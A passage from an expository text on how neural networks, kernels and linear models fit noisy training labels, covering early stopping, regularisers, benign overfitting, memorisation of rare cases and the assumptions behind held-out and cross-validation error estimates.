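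Neural networks often go through the same two phases as the one that Baygorrea and Gomes trained on MNIST. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) had found much the same when they replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the training labels with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fitted the noise.

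### A guarantee for early-stopped networks

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that this happens in a simplified setting. They assume the following:

- The inputs have length 1 and form K tight clusters of roughly equal size. Every input lies within a small distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre, and the centres are distinct enough for the network to tell apart.
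- All the inputs in a cluster have the same correct label. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes are at least δ apart.
- In each cluster, at most a share δ/8 of the labels are wrong.
- The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function and random starting weights. Gradient descent on squared error trains only the weights into that layer. The layer must be wide, but the required width depends on the clusters and not on the number of examples.

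With high probability, after at most on the order of K steps, the network gives the correct label to every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre, including the training examples whose recorded labels are wrong.

The proof follows the same logic as the filter, with X replaced by the Jacobian, a table of how much each prediction changes when each weight changes. Inputs in one cluster have nearly identical rows in this table, so their common label lies along directions with large singular values, whereas a wrong label differs from its neighbours' and lies mostly along directions with small ones. To fit a wrong label, the network has to turn a tiny difference between inputs into a large difference between outputs. Li and colleagues prove that this requires the weights to move a distance of order δ/ε₀ or more from their starting point, while the early-stopped network's weights move only about the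 square root of K if the clusters are tight enough. They checked this on a real network that separated aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 10,000 images, only 10 to 20 singular values of the Jacobian exceeded a tenth of the largest.

For two classes labelled −1 and +1, δ is 2 and the theorem tolerates a quarter of the labels being wrong. For ten classes spaced evenly between −1 and 1, it tolerates under 3 per cent. That limit is very conservative compared with the result of the paper's MNIST experiment, in which half of the training labels were replaced with random ones and the early-stopped network still gave nearly all the training images their true class.

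The more serious limitation is the assumption of equal clusters, which excludes the case of a single patient with a rare disease, whose correct label this kind of learner could not distinguish from an error. The stopping time also depends on properties of the clusters that nobody knows for real data.

### Random labels with the regularisers switched on

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether ordinary regularisers are strong enough to have this effect on large networks. They trained image networks on completely random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

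They tried three common regularisers. Weight decay is a ridge penalty on the network's weights. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly altered copies of each image, such as cropped or rotated ones.

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" tested whether networks could fit random labels on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with weight decay at each network's default strength. A small version of Google's Inception network and a plain network with three hidden layers both fitted 100 per cent of the labels, and a plain network with one hidden layer fitted 99.21 per cent. AlexNet, an older design, failed to converge. Inception fitted 99.93 per cent with random cropping and 99.28 per cent with flips and rotations, though training took longer in both cases.

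On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of random labels with no regulariser, 87.81 per cent with weight decay, and 91.18 per cent with weight decay and dropout. Test accuracy was about 0.1 per cent each time, as expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues hadn't tuned any settings for random labels, so the increase after adding dropout may not mean much.

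The same regularisers raised test accuracy on the real ImageNet labels from 59.80 per cent with none to 77.84 per cent with all three. But 59.80 per cent is still far above chance, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap. They also pointed out that uniform stability can't explain why these networks do well on real labels, because it is a property of the learner that doesn't depend on the labels. A learner with a small β would also have a small gap on random labels, but these networks have an enormous one, so they are not uniformly stable.

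Capacity explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights, where d is now the number of values in each input, can fit any labels on n examples. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network had 1.65 million.

Zhang and colleagues used regularisation strengths that others had chosen for real labels, but Arpit and colleagues varied the strength. They trained a small AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10 at each setting of six regularisers, once with real labels and once with random ones. The regularisers were dropout (at rates from 0 to 0.9), weight decay (from 0 to 1), dropout on the inputs, random noise added to the inputs, random noise added to the hidden layers, and dropout combined with adversarial training, which trains the network on images slightly altered to fool it. For each regulariser,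 they compared the final training accuracy on random labels with the best validation accuracy on real ones.

A useful regulariser should lower training accuracy on noise without lowering validation accuracy on real data. In Arpit and colleagues' comparison, dropout came closest to this, especially when combined with adversarial training. They present the results as curves and give no figures for the size of the effect. They describe the effect as a limit on the speed of memorisation, so a network that fits less noise in a fixed number of epochs might still fit all of it if trained for longer.

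### An extra variable for each label

General-purpose regularisers restrain the whole network in order to stop it from fitting a few bad labels. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, instead gave every training example a variable of its own, bᵢ, to absorb whatever the network finds hard to fit. Training minimises

½ × Σ (f(xᵢ) + λbᵢ − yᵢ)²

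where f is the network and every bᵢ starts at zero. After training they throw the extra variables away and predict with f alone.

To see why this works, take a network so wide that its Jacobian barely changes during training. Let r be the part of the labels in one direction that the sum f + λb has not yet fitted. Each step of gradient descent moves the network's predictions in that direction by an amount proportional to d²r, and moves λb by an amount proportional to λ²r. The two share out the labels in the ratio d² to λ². When the sum fits every label exactly, the network's own share is

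d²/(d² + λ²)

which is ridge regression again, with λ² as the penalty. Hu and colleagues prove the equivalence, and show that a penalty on the distance between the weights and their starting values leads to the same solution. The individual columns in the example of the mistyped labels do the same job as the extra variables. If we fit that model by gradient descent without any penalty and then delete those columns, every patient in the group gets a prediction of 0.89, including the five with the wrong label.

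Hu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a standard 34-layer network, replacing a share of the training labels with random wrong classes. They compared it with ordinary training stopped at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The figures are accuracies on correctly labelled test images after training with squared error loss.

| Wrong training labels | Ordinary training, stopped early | Extra variables, last epoch |
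|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 88.9% |
| 60% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

This method doesn't require choosing when to stop training. At 60 per cent noise, the last epoch was within 0.1 points of the best one. But the theory doesn't account for these results, because the weights of the 34-layer network probably move too far for the wide-network approximation to hold, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

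The method still requires choosing λ, and the best value depends on how noisy the labels are. In the error bound for wide networks, one term grows with λ and another is proportional to σ/λ, where σ is the level of label noise. The extra variables also do not separate wrong labels from rare ones, because they absorb whatever lies along the weak directions, including correct labels for unusual cases.

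### A penalty on recognising individual images

Another way to target individual examples builds on the extra output layer that Becker and colleagues trained to predict a random label for each image. This layer, which they call a random-label prediction head, takes the network's final internal representation of the image as its input. On ImageNet they used 100,000 different random labels, so about 13 images shared each one.

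One method reduces memorisation by adding a penalty that rises steeply with the head's confidence in the correct random label. The penalty adjusts only the layers below the head, while the head is still trained to predict the labels. The lower layers are therefore trained against the head, which pushes them to discard details that identify individual images.

Becker and colleagues then gave 10 per cent of the ImageNet training images wrong class labels. As they strengthened the penalty, the network fitted fewer of these wrong labels, while its training accuracy on the correctly labelled images stayed high. Test accuracy was highest at a penalty weight of 100,000, ten times the best weight without the added wrong labels. In a control without the added wrong labels, they reshuffled the random labels every epoch so that the head had nothing to learn. Test accuracy didn't improve, so the benefit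 doesn't come from a side effect of the extra loss.

In the same set-up, the older methods of dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (which replaces each label with a slightly less certain one) improved test accuracy by similar amounts. Sufficiently strong weight decay also cut the fitting of wrong labels to almost zero. Becker and colleagues recommend their penalty mainly as a research tool, because researchers can apply it to a chosen layer.

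It is less clear that the penalty removes memorisation from the network as a whole. A fresh head trained on a frozen penalised network predicted only about 15 per cent of the random labels, compared with 70 per cent for an ordinary network, so the final layer had lost detail. But heads attached to layers 2 to 6 predicted more random labels than they did without the penalty. On CIFAR-100, where the penalty lowered test accuracy, the network's accuracy on its real training labels didn't change even when the fresh head's accuracy on random labels fell to chance. The generalisation gap therefore widened, and since the average of Feldman's scores nearly equals that gap, label memorisation in his sense increased.

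### Choosing the strength

With weight decay at its default strength, Zhang and colleagues' network could fit 88 per cent of random labels on ImageNet, whereas strong weight decay almost stopped Becker and colleagues' network from fitting wrong labels. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because the networks differed and nine tenths of the labels in the later experiment were correct, so its network had real patterns to learn first. Still, asking whether weight decay prevents memorisation makes little sense without specifying its strength and the network.

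We can't use training error to choose the strength of the penalty. In ridge regression, the part of the labels left unfitted in each direction is z × λ/(d² + λ), which grows with λ, so training error is always lowest at λ = 0. More steps of gradient descent also leave less of the labels unfitted, so they always lower training error too. The ideal fraction to keep in a direction is θ²/(θ² + σ²), but the training labels provide only z, which combines the true pattern and the noise.

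The choice therefore needs information that the fit hasn't already used, usually held-out labels in cross-validation. An audit of the labels can also help. If a hospital rechecks a sample of its records and finds that clerks mistype 5 per cent of the outcomes, then a model that matches more than about 95 per cent of its training labels has almost certainly reproduced some of the mistakes. A model that matches fewer may have reproduced some too, while getting some correctly recorded patients wrong.

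## Whether fitting noisy labels harms prediction

The usual argument for stopping a learner from fitting noise has three premises:

1. Some training labels are noise.
2. Fitting that noise changes the learner's predictions on new inputs.
3. Those changes raise the population error.

All three hold for the nearest-neighbour rule. Suppose a clerk mistypes one outcome in twenty at random, and every new patient has plenty of close neighbours whose correct label matches their own. The rule copies the recorded label of the closest neighbour, so it is wrong for about 5 per cent of new patients. A majority vote among the fifteen nearest patients would almost never be wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes's small MNIST network also got worse as it fitted the wrong labels.

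But the second premise can fail. If we add a lookup table that overrides the fifteen-patient vote for anyone in the training set, the combined rule fits every training label, including the wrong ones. New patients aren't in the table, so their predictions don't change, and neither does the population error. This rule is artificial, but some ordinary learners come close to it.

### Noise in directions that new inputs barely touch

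One such learner is the linear model with an extra column for each patient. It can store the clerk's mistakes in those columns, which don't affect its predictions for new patients.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives general conditions under which this happens. The paper studies linear regression with more coefficients than examples. Many sets of coefficients can then fit the labels exactly, and the paper analyses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as its penalty goes to zero.

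Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. Two quantities measure how many directions remain after the first k:

r_k = (Σ vᵢ) / v_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²

where the sums run over i > k. If p directions remain and all have the same variance, both quantities equal p. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constants, fitting the noise adds

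σ² × (k*/n + n/R_k*)

to the expected squared error. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k* coefficients from n noisy labels. The second is the cost of the noise that goes into the remaining directions. Bartlett and colleagues call the inputs benign if, as n grows,

r₀/n → 0, k*/n → 0 and n/R_k* → 0

The condition on r₀ ensures that the fit still recovers the true pattern. In words, the inputs need a few strong directions and far more weak ones than there are examples, and the total variance of the weak directions must be small compared with n.

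Suppose there are 1,000 examples, with ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. Then r₀ is 20, k* is 10 and R_k* is 100,000. Each of the two noise terms is 0.01, so fitting all the noise adds about 2 per cent of σ² to the prediction error, ignoring constant factors. With only 2,000 weak directions, the added error would be of the same order as σ².

The weak directions play the same role as the individual columns. Each example has a nearly unique combination of 100,000 weak inputs, so the model can fit that example's noise by slightly changing all their coefficients. These changes mostly cancel out on a new example because its combination of weak inputs is unrelated. The total variance of the weak directions, 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10, also acts on the strong directions like a ridge penalty of λ = 10. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*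 (2025) calls this effect "self-induced regularization".

Real data may not meet these conditions. If the inputs have infinitely many directions and their distribution stays fixed as n grows, the variances must decline at a rate within a very narrow range. The range is much wider when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. The theory also assumes that the average label is a linear function of the inputs. Without that assumption, the interpolating fit is generally not the best linear predictor even in the limit, however favourable the variances, according to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022).

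Benign overfitting means only that fitting the noise does little harm to prediction. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, point out that under the same conditions some standard method that doesn't interpolate, such as a suitably regularised one, is also optimal. So these results give no reason to prefer fitting the noise.

### Rare cases that look like errors

Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner can't always avoid fitting noisy labels without also failing to fit some correct ones, even if fitting the noise does harm.

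Suppose the population consists of many small groups, such as patients with different diseases, and the learner can't predict a group's label without a training example from that group. Many groups will appear exactly once in a large training set. Some of these are outliers that will hardly ever recur. Others make up about one in n future cases, so learning their labels is worthwhile. One example from each group is not enough to distinguish the two kinds.

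Feldman proves that every single-member group whose label the learner fails to fit adds at least τ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner, where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. This is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared exactly once among n examples.

He calculates this for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups that follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Here τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the examples are the only member of their group. A learner that guesses the labels of these examples from ten equally common classes gets nine tenths of them wrong, so its excess error is about 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. The best possible learner has an error of about 15 per cent, because it too must guess for groups it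 has never seen.

The result extends to noisy labels. If a lone example's recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label by a margin κ, not fitting it adds κτ to the expected error. With two equally likely classes and a clerk who mistypes one label in twenty, κ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The learner should therefore memorise the labels of all these lone examples, although one in twenty is wrong.

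Feldman accepts that memorising a mislabelled patient's label can do harm when the patient has many similar neighbours, whose labels reveal the mistake. The argument also depends on how much of the data is rare and how noisy the labels are. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors may reduce accuracy when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how well such theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

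Some indirect evidence comes from differential privacy, a family of training methods that strictly limit how much any one example can affect the result. Feldman cites work from 2017 in which Papernot and colleagues trained the same models with and without it. With differential privacy, accuracy fell from 99.2 to 98 per cent on MNIST, and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. But these methods also add random noise during training, so the drop isn't purely due to preventing memorisation.

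### What happens when the memorised images are removed

Feldman and Zhang tested the long-tail argument more directly. They estimated that about 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Retraining without these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images included ambiguous and mislabelled ones as well as unusual ones, but as a group they still contributed more to test accuracy than randomly chosen images.

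The theory also makes a stronger prediction, that individual memorised images should help with individual test images. Feldman and Zhang estimated how much each training image raised the accuracy on each test image of the same class. They kept the pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9 per cent of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large.

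On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs and retrained the network without the training images in those pairs, which were at most 2 per cent of the data. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop, so memorising these labels gave almost no benefit on other test images.

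Some of the matched images, however, were too similar to be evidence of learning about a rare group. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. More than 80 per cent of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs looked alike but did not come from the same set of photographs. Feldman and Zhang also chose the training images for their effect on this test set, so removing them would probably reduce accuracy less on a different test set. Even so, the experiments show that memorising labels improved the network's predictions on images outside its training set.

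### Deep networks that gain nothing from stopping early

The long-tail argument concerns correct labels that look like noise. Fitting random labels offers no such benefit, so one would expect a network to do best if training stops before it fits them. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested this on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" by coin toss. During training, they tracked the error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs and the share of automobile labels the network had not yet fitted.

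They compared a network with fixed random features, in which only the final layer was trained, to convolutional networks of two, four and six layers and two deeper residual networks. Each design came in three sizes, with roughly 1, 10 and 100 trained weights per image. They trained the full networks for 1,500 epochs without weight decay or altered copies of the images. Most curves average about 30 runs.

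As the usual argument predicts, test error eventually rose for the fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower networks as they fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks instead reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label, and stopping earlier brought no visible gain.

The test set contains no automobiles, so a network could recognise them as a separate kind of image and memorise their labels without disturbing its predictions for cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 of the cats and dogs. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks still reached their lowest average test error after fitting all the random labels. Some then got visibly worse, though less so than the two-layer and fixed-feature networks.

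In further runs they used cross-entropy loss with randomly altered images, changed the optimiser and batch size, and raised the share of random labels to as much as 80 per cent. The large residual network still ended close to its lowest test error, although that lowest error varied widely with the conditions.

These experiments compare each network only with its own earlier epochs, so they don't show that noisy labels are harmless or that other forms of regularisation wouldn't help. For example, Hu and colleagues' extra variables beat early stopping on a deep network.

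### The rules-and-facts model

To explain how the lowest test error could come at the very end of training, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used a simplified problem that allows exact calculation, taken from *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026). Each input is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a hidden linear rule, which gives "yes" when a certain weighted sum of these numbers is positive. Otherwise the label is a coin flip, which the paper calls a fact because it has to be memorised, like the name of a capital city. To the learner, these facts are label noise. Half of the coin flips agree with the rule by chance, so with ε = 0.1 about 5 per cent of the labels contradict it.

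The learner uses a kernel, a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs, and predicts from a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training examples. If n and d are both large, then for a wide class of kernels the table of similarities between training examples is effectively

K = μ₁²C + μ⋆²I

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the errors. C is XXᵀ/d, which measures how far two inputs point in the same direction. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first part learns the rule. The second makes each example similar only to itself, and so lets the learner fit any label without changing other predictions.

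Training without a penalty eventually fits every label exactly, but the two parts share the work. In a direction where C has eigenvalue s, the part that carries over to new inputs receives the fraction

s/(s + b), where b = μ⋆²/μ₁²

This is the ridge formula again, so b is a penalty built into the kernel.

The best value of b follows from the rule for the ideal fraction, which is the variance of the true pattern divided by the total variance. The labels correlate with the hidden weighted sum to the extent a = (1 − ε)√(2/π). In a direction with eigenvalue s, the pattern therefore has variance a²s, and everything else in the labels acts as noise of variance 1 − a². The ideal fraction is s/(s + b_c), with

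b_c = (1 − a²)/a² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

Farné and colleagues describe each kernel by the angle γ = arctan(μ₁/μ⋆), which is large when the built-in penalty is small. In these terms the threshold is

γ_c(ε) = arctan(1/√b_c)

For ε = 0.1, b_c is π/1.62 − 1, or about 0.939. Its inverse square root is 1.032, and the arctangent of that is 0.801 radians, or about 0.255π.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that the threshold separates three regimes:

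- If γ is above γ_c, the built-in penalty is too weak. Test error falls, reaches a minimum and then rises as the learner fits the random labels, so early stopping helps.
- If γ is below γ_c, the built-in penalty is too strong. Test error falls all the way to interpolation and stopping early can only hurt, but the final predictor is still worse than a better-chosen kernel would give.
- If γ equals γ_c, the built-in penalty is exactly right. The predictor that fits every label, noise included, has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

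The threshold depends only on the share of random labels, not on the amount of data. For example, a kernel with an angle of π/5 does best when trained to the end if that share, ε, is below about 0.263. Above that, early stopping helps, but by only a few tenths of a percentage point in much of the mapped range.

### Why tuned ridge can beat early stopping

The kernel for a very wide network of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, has μ₁² = 0.25 and μ⋆² of about 0.091. That gives b = 0.363 and an angle of about 0.33π, so for ε = 0.1 its built-in penalty is too weak. An explicit ridge penalty simply adds to b. Adding 0.939 − 0.363 = 0.576 produces the ideal fraction in every direction at once. (In the original units this is λ = 0.576 × μ₁², or 0.144.)

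Early stopping can't do this. The ridge penalty that would have the same effect as stopping at time τ is

(s + b)/(exp(τ(s + b)) − 1)

which depends on s. If we choose τ to match the required 0.576 at s = 1, the equivalent penalty is only 0.18 at s = 3 but 0.91 at s = 0.1. The strong directions then get too little shrinkage and the weak ones too much.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that when γ is above γ_c, no stopping time gives an error as low as the best ridge penalty does. The difference is tiny if training starts from zero and larger if it starts from random coefficients. The tuned ridge fit doesn't interpolate, so for kernels like this one, fitting the noise exactly raises the error, and the usual advice against it is right.

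### How far these results reach

The kernel at γ_c is optimal only among kernel methods of this kind. With ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, Farné and colleagues calculate that the best kernel misclassifies 20.8 per cent of new inputs, compared with 20.1 per cent for the best possible method. The kernel's relative disadvantage grows with more data, because its error falls in proportion to 1/√(n/d) and the best possible error in proportion to 1/(n/d). They describe a method that would achieve the faster rate but couldn't memorise the random labels. Whether a neural network could do both is an open question. Even among kernels, the result depends on using squared error. With hinge loss, which support vector machines use, achieving the lowest test error requires leaving some of the random labels unmemorised.

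The kernels are also fixed in advance, whereas a deep network learns its own features. Farné and colleagues looked for a similar balance in trained networks. They trained a four-layer network on cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles, froze its features and refitted the final layer with a range of ridge penalties. At the penalty with the lowest test error, the network still fitted every automobile's random label. With random features, the network at the best penalty failed to fit a substantial share of those labels. The trained network's behaviour resembles that of the critical kernel, but nobody has explained how training would produce such features, or shown that the deep networks in the early-stopping experiments have them.

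Theories of networks that do learn features so far support stopping training early. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) both analyse shallow networks and conclude that fitting noisy labels eventually makes predictions worse. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová acknowledge both results. Test error also rose for the two-layer networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments. There is still no comparable theory for deep networks, where stopping early brought no benefit in the experiments.

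A predictor that fits every training label repeats every labelling mistake when applied to the training examples, even if it is accurate on new cases. This matters if a hospital uses the model to check its old records, or if the same patients come back. A regularised model could correct some of those mistakes.

Memorisation and poor generalisation are therefore separate properties. In the rules-and-facts model with ε = 0.1, a purely linear learner with the best ridge penalty and the critical kernel both misclassify 20.8 per cent of new inputs, even though the kernel reproduces all the random labels and the linear learner misses many of them. The kernel has a larger generalisation gap only because its training error is zero.

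## What held-out validation measures, and what it assumes

A predictor that reproduces every noisy label may do well on new cases or may be worthless, and its training error is zero either way. Held-out labels can tell the two apart, but only if three premises hold:

1. The noise in the held-out labels is independent of everything the learner saw.
2. The predictor was final before anyone consulted the held-out labels.
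3. The held-out cases resemble the cases the predictor will meet in use, and the predictor treats both alike.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 further coin-flip patients and trains on none of them. A lookup table, a nearest-neighbour rule or a huge network that has memorised the first 100 labels will still give an answer for each new patient. The new coin tosses are independent of the old ones, so each answer is right with probability one half. Nobody can adjust the answers after seeing the labels. The number of correct answers therefore behaves like the number of heads in 1,000 tosses, however much the predictor has memorised. Because of the third premise, the hospital can expect the same result for next year's patients.

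Each premise can fail without anyone noticing. When a patient's record appears in both the training and validation sets, the same noise is in both. If every fold has a fixed number of "yes" labels, the training labels give information about the held-out ones. Someone who tries fifty models on one validation set and keeps the best has used the held-out labels to choose the predictor. Even if all the premises hold, the labels can contain a systematic error, which raises the held-out score of any model that has learned it.

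### The margin for chance

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows how far chance can move the score. If m held-out examples are independent draws and each loss lies between 0 and 1, then

P(|held-out error − population error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95 per cent margin of

ε = √(ln 40 / (2m))

For m = 1,000 held-out examples, the margin is √(3.689/2,000) = 0.043, or about 4.3 percentage points. It is 30 points for 20 examples, 14 for 100 and 1.4 for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

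The bound doesn't depend on the number of coefficients or the training method, so the margin is the same for a single yes-or-no rule as for a network with a billion weights. The proof needs only that, once the predictor is final, each held-out loss is an independent draw whose expected value is the population error. Training losses don't meet this condition, because the learner chose the predictor to make them small. The lookup table, for example, has a training error of 0 on 100 coin flips and a population error of 0.5. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to its training error would wrongly put the probability of such a gap below one in 10²¹.

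The bound is usually wider than necessary because it has to hold for every possible error rate. With 1,000 examples, the normal approximation gives a margin of 3.1 percentage points when the population error is 50 per cent and 1.4 points when it is 5 per cent.

A more common mistake is to count all the data points as m when only some are independent. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a model meant for new people, these are 30 independent cases. If each person contributes 20 segments, the Hoeffding margin is 25 points, rather than the 5.5 points that 600 independent segments would give.

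### The error of a procedure, not of one model

In k-fold cross-validation, each model predicts a fold whose labels it was not trained on, so a model that memorises labels set by coin flips scores at about chance. But the score measures the k models trained during cross-validation, and the final model is trained on more examples than any of them.

For least squares with p Gaussian inputs, a correct linear model and n training examples, the expected squared error on new cases is

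σ² × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

With 100 examples and 20 inputs, the expected error on new data is 1.25σ². Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80 examples at a time, so its score averages 1.34σ². The average is 1.29σ² with ten folds and 1.26σ² with leave-one-out.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, found the same pessimism in simulations. With 50 examples and 500 inputs, a penalised linear model had an average squared error of 2.37, while ten-fold cross-validation gave 2.61 on average. With 100 examples the two figures were 1.54 and 1.61. (A sentence in their paper puts the bias the other way round, but their tables all show the estimate on the high side.)

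Their main result concerns a less obvious difference. The population error of the model fitted to this particular training set is one quantity, and the average population error over all training sets of the same size is another. Practitioners usually want the former. Bates and colleagues proved that, for least squares with Gaussian noise and a correct linear model, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of it once the inputs are given. The proof is short:

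- The fitted model's population error depends on the training labels only through the fitted coefficients.
- Adding any linear function of the inputs to the labels shifts the coefficients by the same amount in every fold, so no held-out residual changes. The cross-validation score therefore depends on the labels only through the residuals of the full fit.
- In the Gaussian linear model, coefficients and residuals are independent.

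A hospital therefore can't tell from its cross-validation score whether its label noise happened to produce bad coefficients. It would learn as much about its model by cross-validating a second dataset with the same inputs and fresh labels. In the case with 100 examples and 20 inputs, label noise makes the fitted model's population error vary with a standard deviation of about 0.09σ², and cross-validation can't detect any of that variation.

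The theorem covers a narrow case. If the number of inputs stays fixed while n grows, the difference between the two errors soon becomes too small to matter. In simulations with logistic regression and regularised linear models, Bates and colleagues found that the score did track the fitted model's own error, but only weakly. A single split avoids the problem if the hospital deploys the model it tested, because Hoeffding's inequality then applies to that model. However, that model never learns from the held-out examples.

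Any guarantee for the final model also has to restrict the learner, since a learner could in principle behave well with 80 examples and badly with 100. Cornec (2010), in *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser*, proves a guarantee for learners that minimise training error, and describes it as a "sanity-check bound". It depends on the VC dimension, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 10, ten folds and 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees with 95 per cent probability only that the score is within 1.7 of the population error. Neither can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

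### Why the error bars are too narrow

People often attach an error bar to a cross-validation score by treating the n held-out losses as independent. But losses in the same fold come from the same model, and each example in one fold helped to train the models that predict the other folds. Let v be the variance of one loss, c₁ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and c₂ the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the score is then

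v/n + c₁ × (n/k − 1)/n + c₂ × (n − n/k)/n

With 100 patients and five folds, the variance of the cross-validated error estimate is 0.01v + 0.19c₁ + 0.80c₂, where v is the variance of a single patient's error, c₁ is the covariance between errors in the same fold, and c₂ is the covariance between errors in different folds. The usual error bar includes only the first term. If both covariances are 1 per cent of v, the variance is 0.0199v, almost twice the usual figure of 0.01v.

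Estimating the covariances from the losses does not give an unbiased estimate of this variance for every distribution. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator does. Let μ be the expected loss. Averages of squares and products of the losses estimate v + μ², c₁ + μ² and c₂ + μ², which are three quantities with four unknowns. The weights in the variance formula add up to 1, so combining the three averages with those weights estimates the variance plus μ².

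In a simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a penalised logistic regression to 90 examples with 1,000 inputs each, only four of which affected the label. The best possible predictor had an error of 20 per cent. Confidence intervals that should have missed the model's population error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. The usual variance estimate was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

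Their remedy, nested cross-validation, checks cross-validation's score against fresh labels from the same dataset. It holds out one fold, runs cross-validation on the rest, and takes the squared difference between that score and the average loss on the held-out fold. Part of this difference comes from which examples happen to be in the held-out fold, and that part can be estimated from the spread of losses within the fold. Subtracting it leaves an estimate of cross-validation's own error, which is steadier when averaged over many random splits. Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem still holds, because it concerns a single run of cross-validation. In a setting very similar to the one above, nested cross-validation cut the misses from 28 to 13 per cent. But with ten folds and 200 random splits, the algorithm as written trains about 20,000 models.

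More recent evidence suggests that the problem is common on real data. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested the usual intervals on 2,047 tabular datasets. These intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean score, with the standard error calculated as the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by √k. They covered the right value only 55 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 95. A multiplier of 1.96 is too small for five scores, but that alone would reduce coverage only to 88 per cent if the folds were independent. Leaving out the division by √k raised coverage to about 87 per cent, though Roth notes that this isn't standard practice.

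### Setting the penalty by cross-validation

Choosing λ is easier than putting an error bar on a score, because it only requires comparing models. Bates and colleagues cite earlier work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in some sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of either. Much of the chance variation affects both models in the same way. For example, a patient with a mistyped label raises the measured error of both.

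Ridge regression doesn't even need refitting, thanks to the leave-one-out shortcut. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) simplifies the shortcut by replacing every leverage with the average leverage, df/n:

GCV(λ) = training error / (1 − df/n)²

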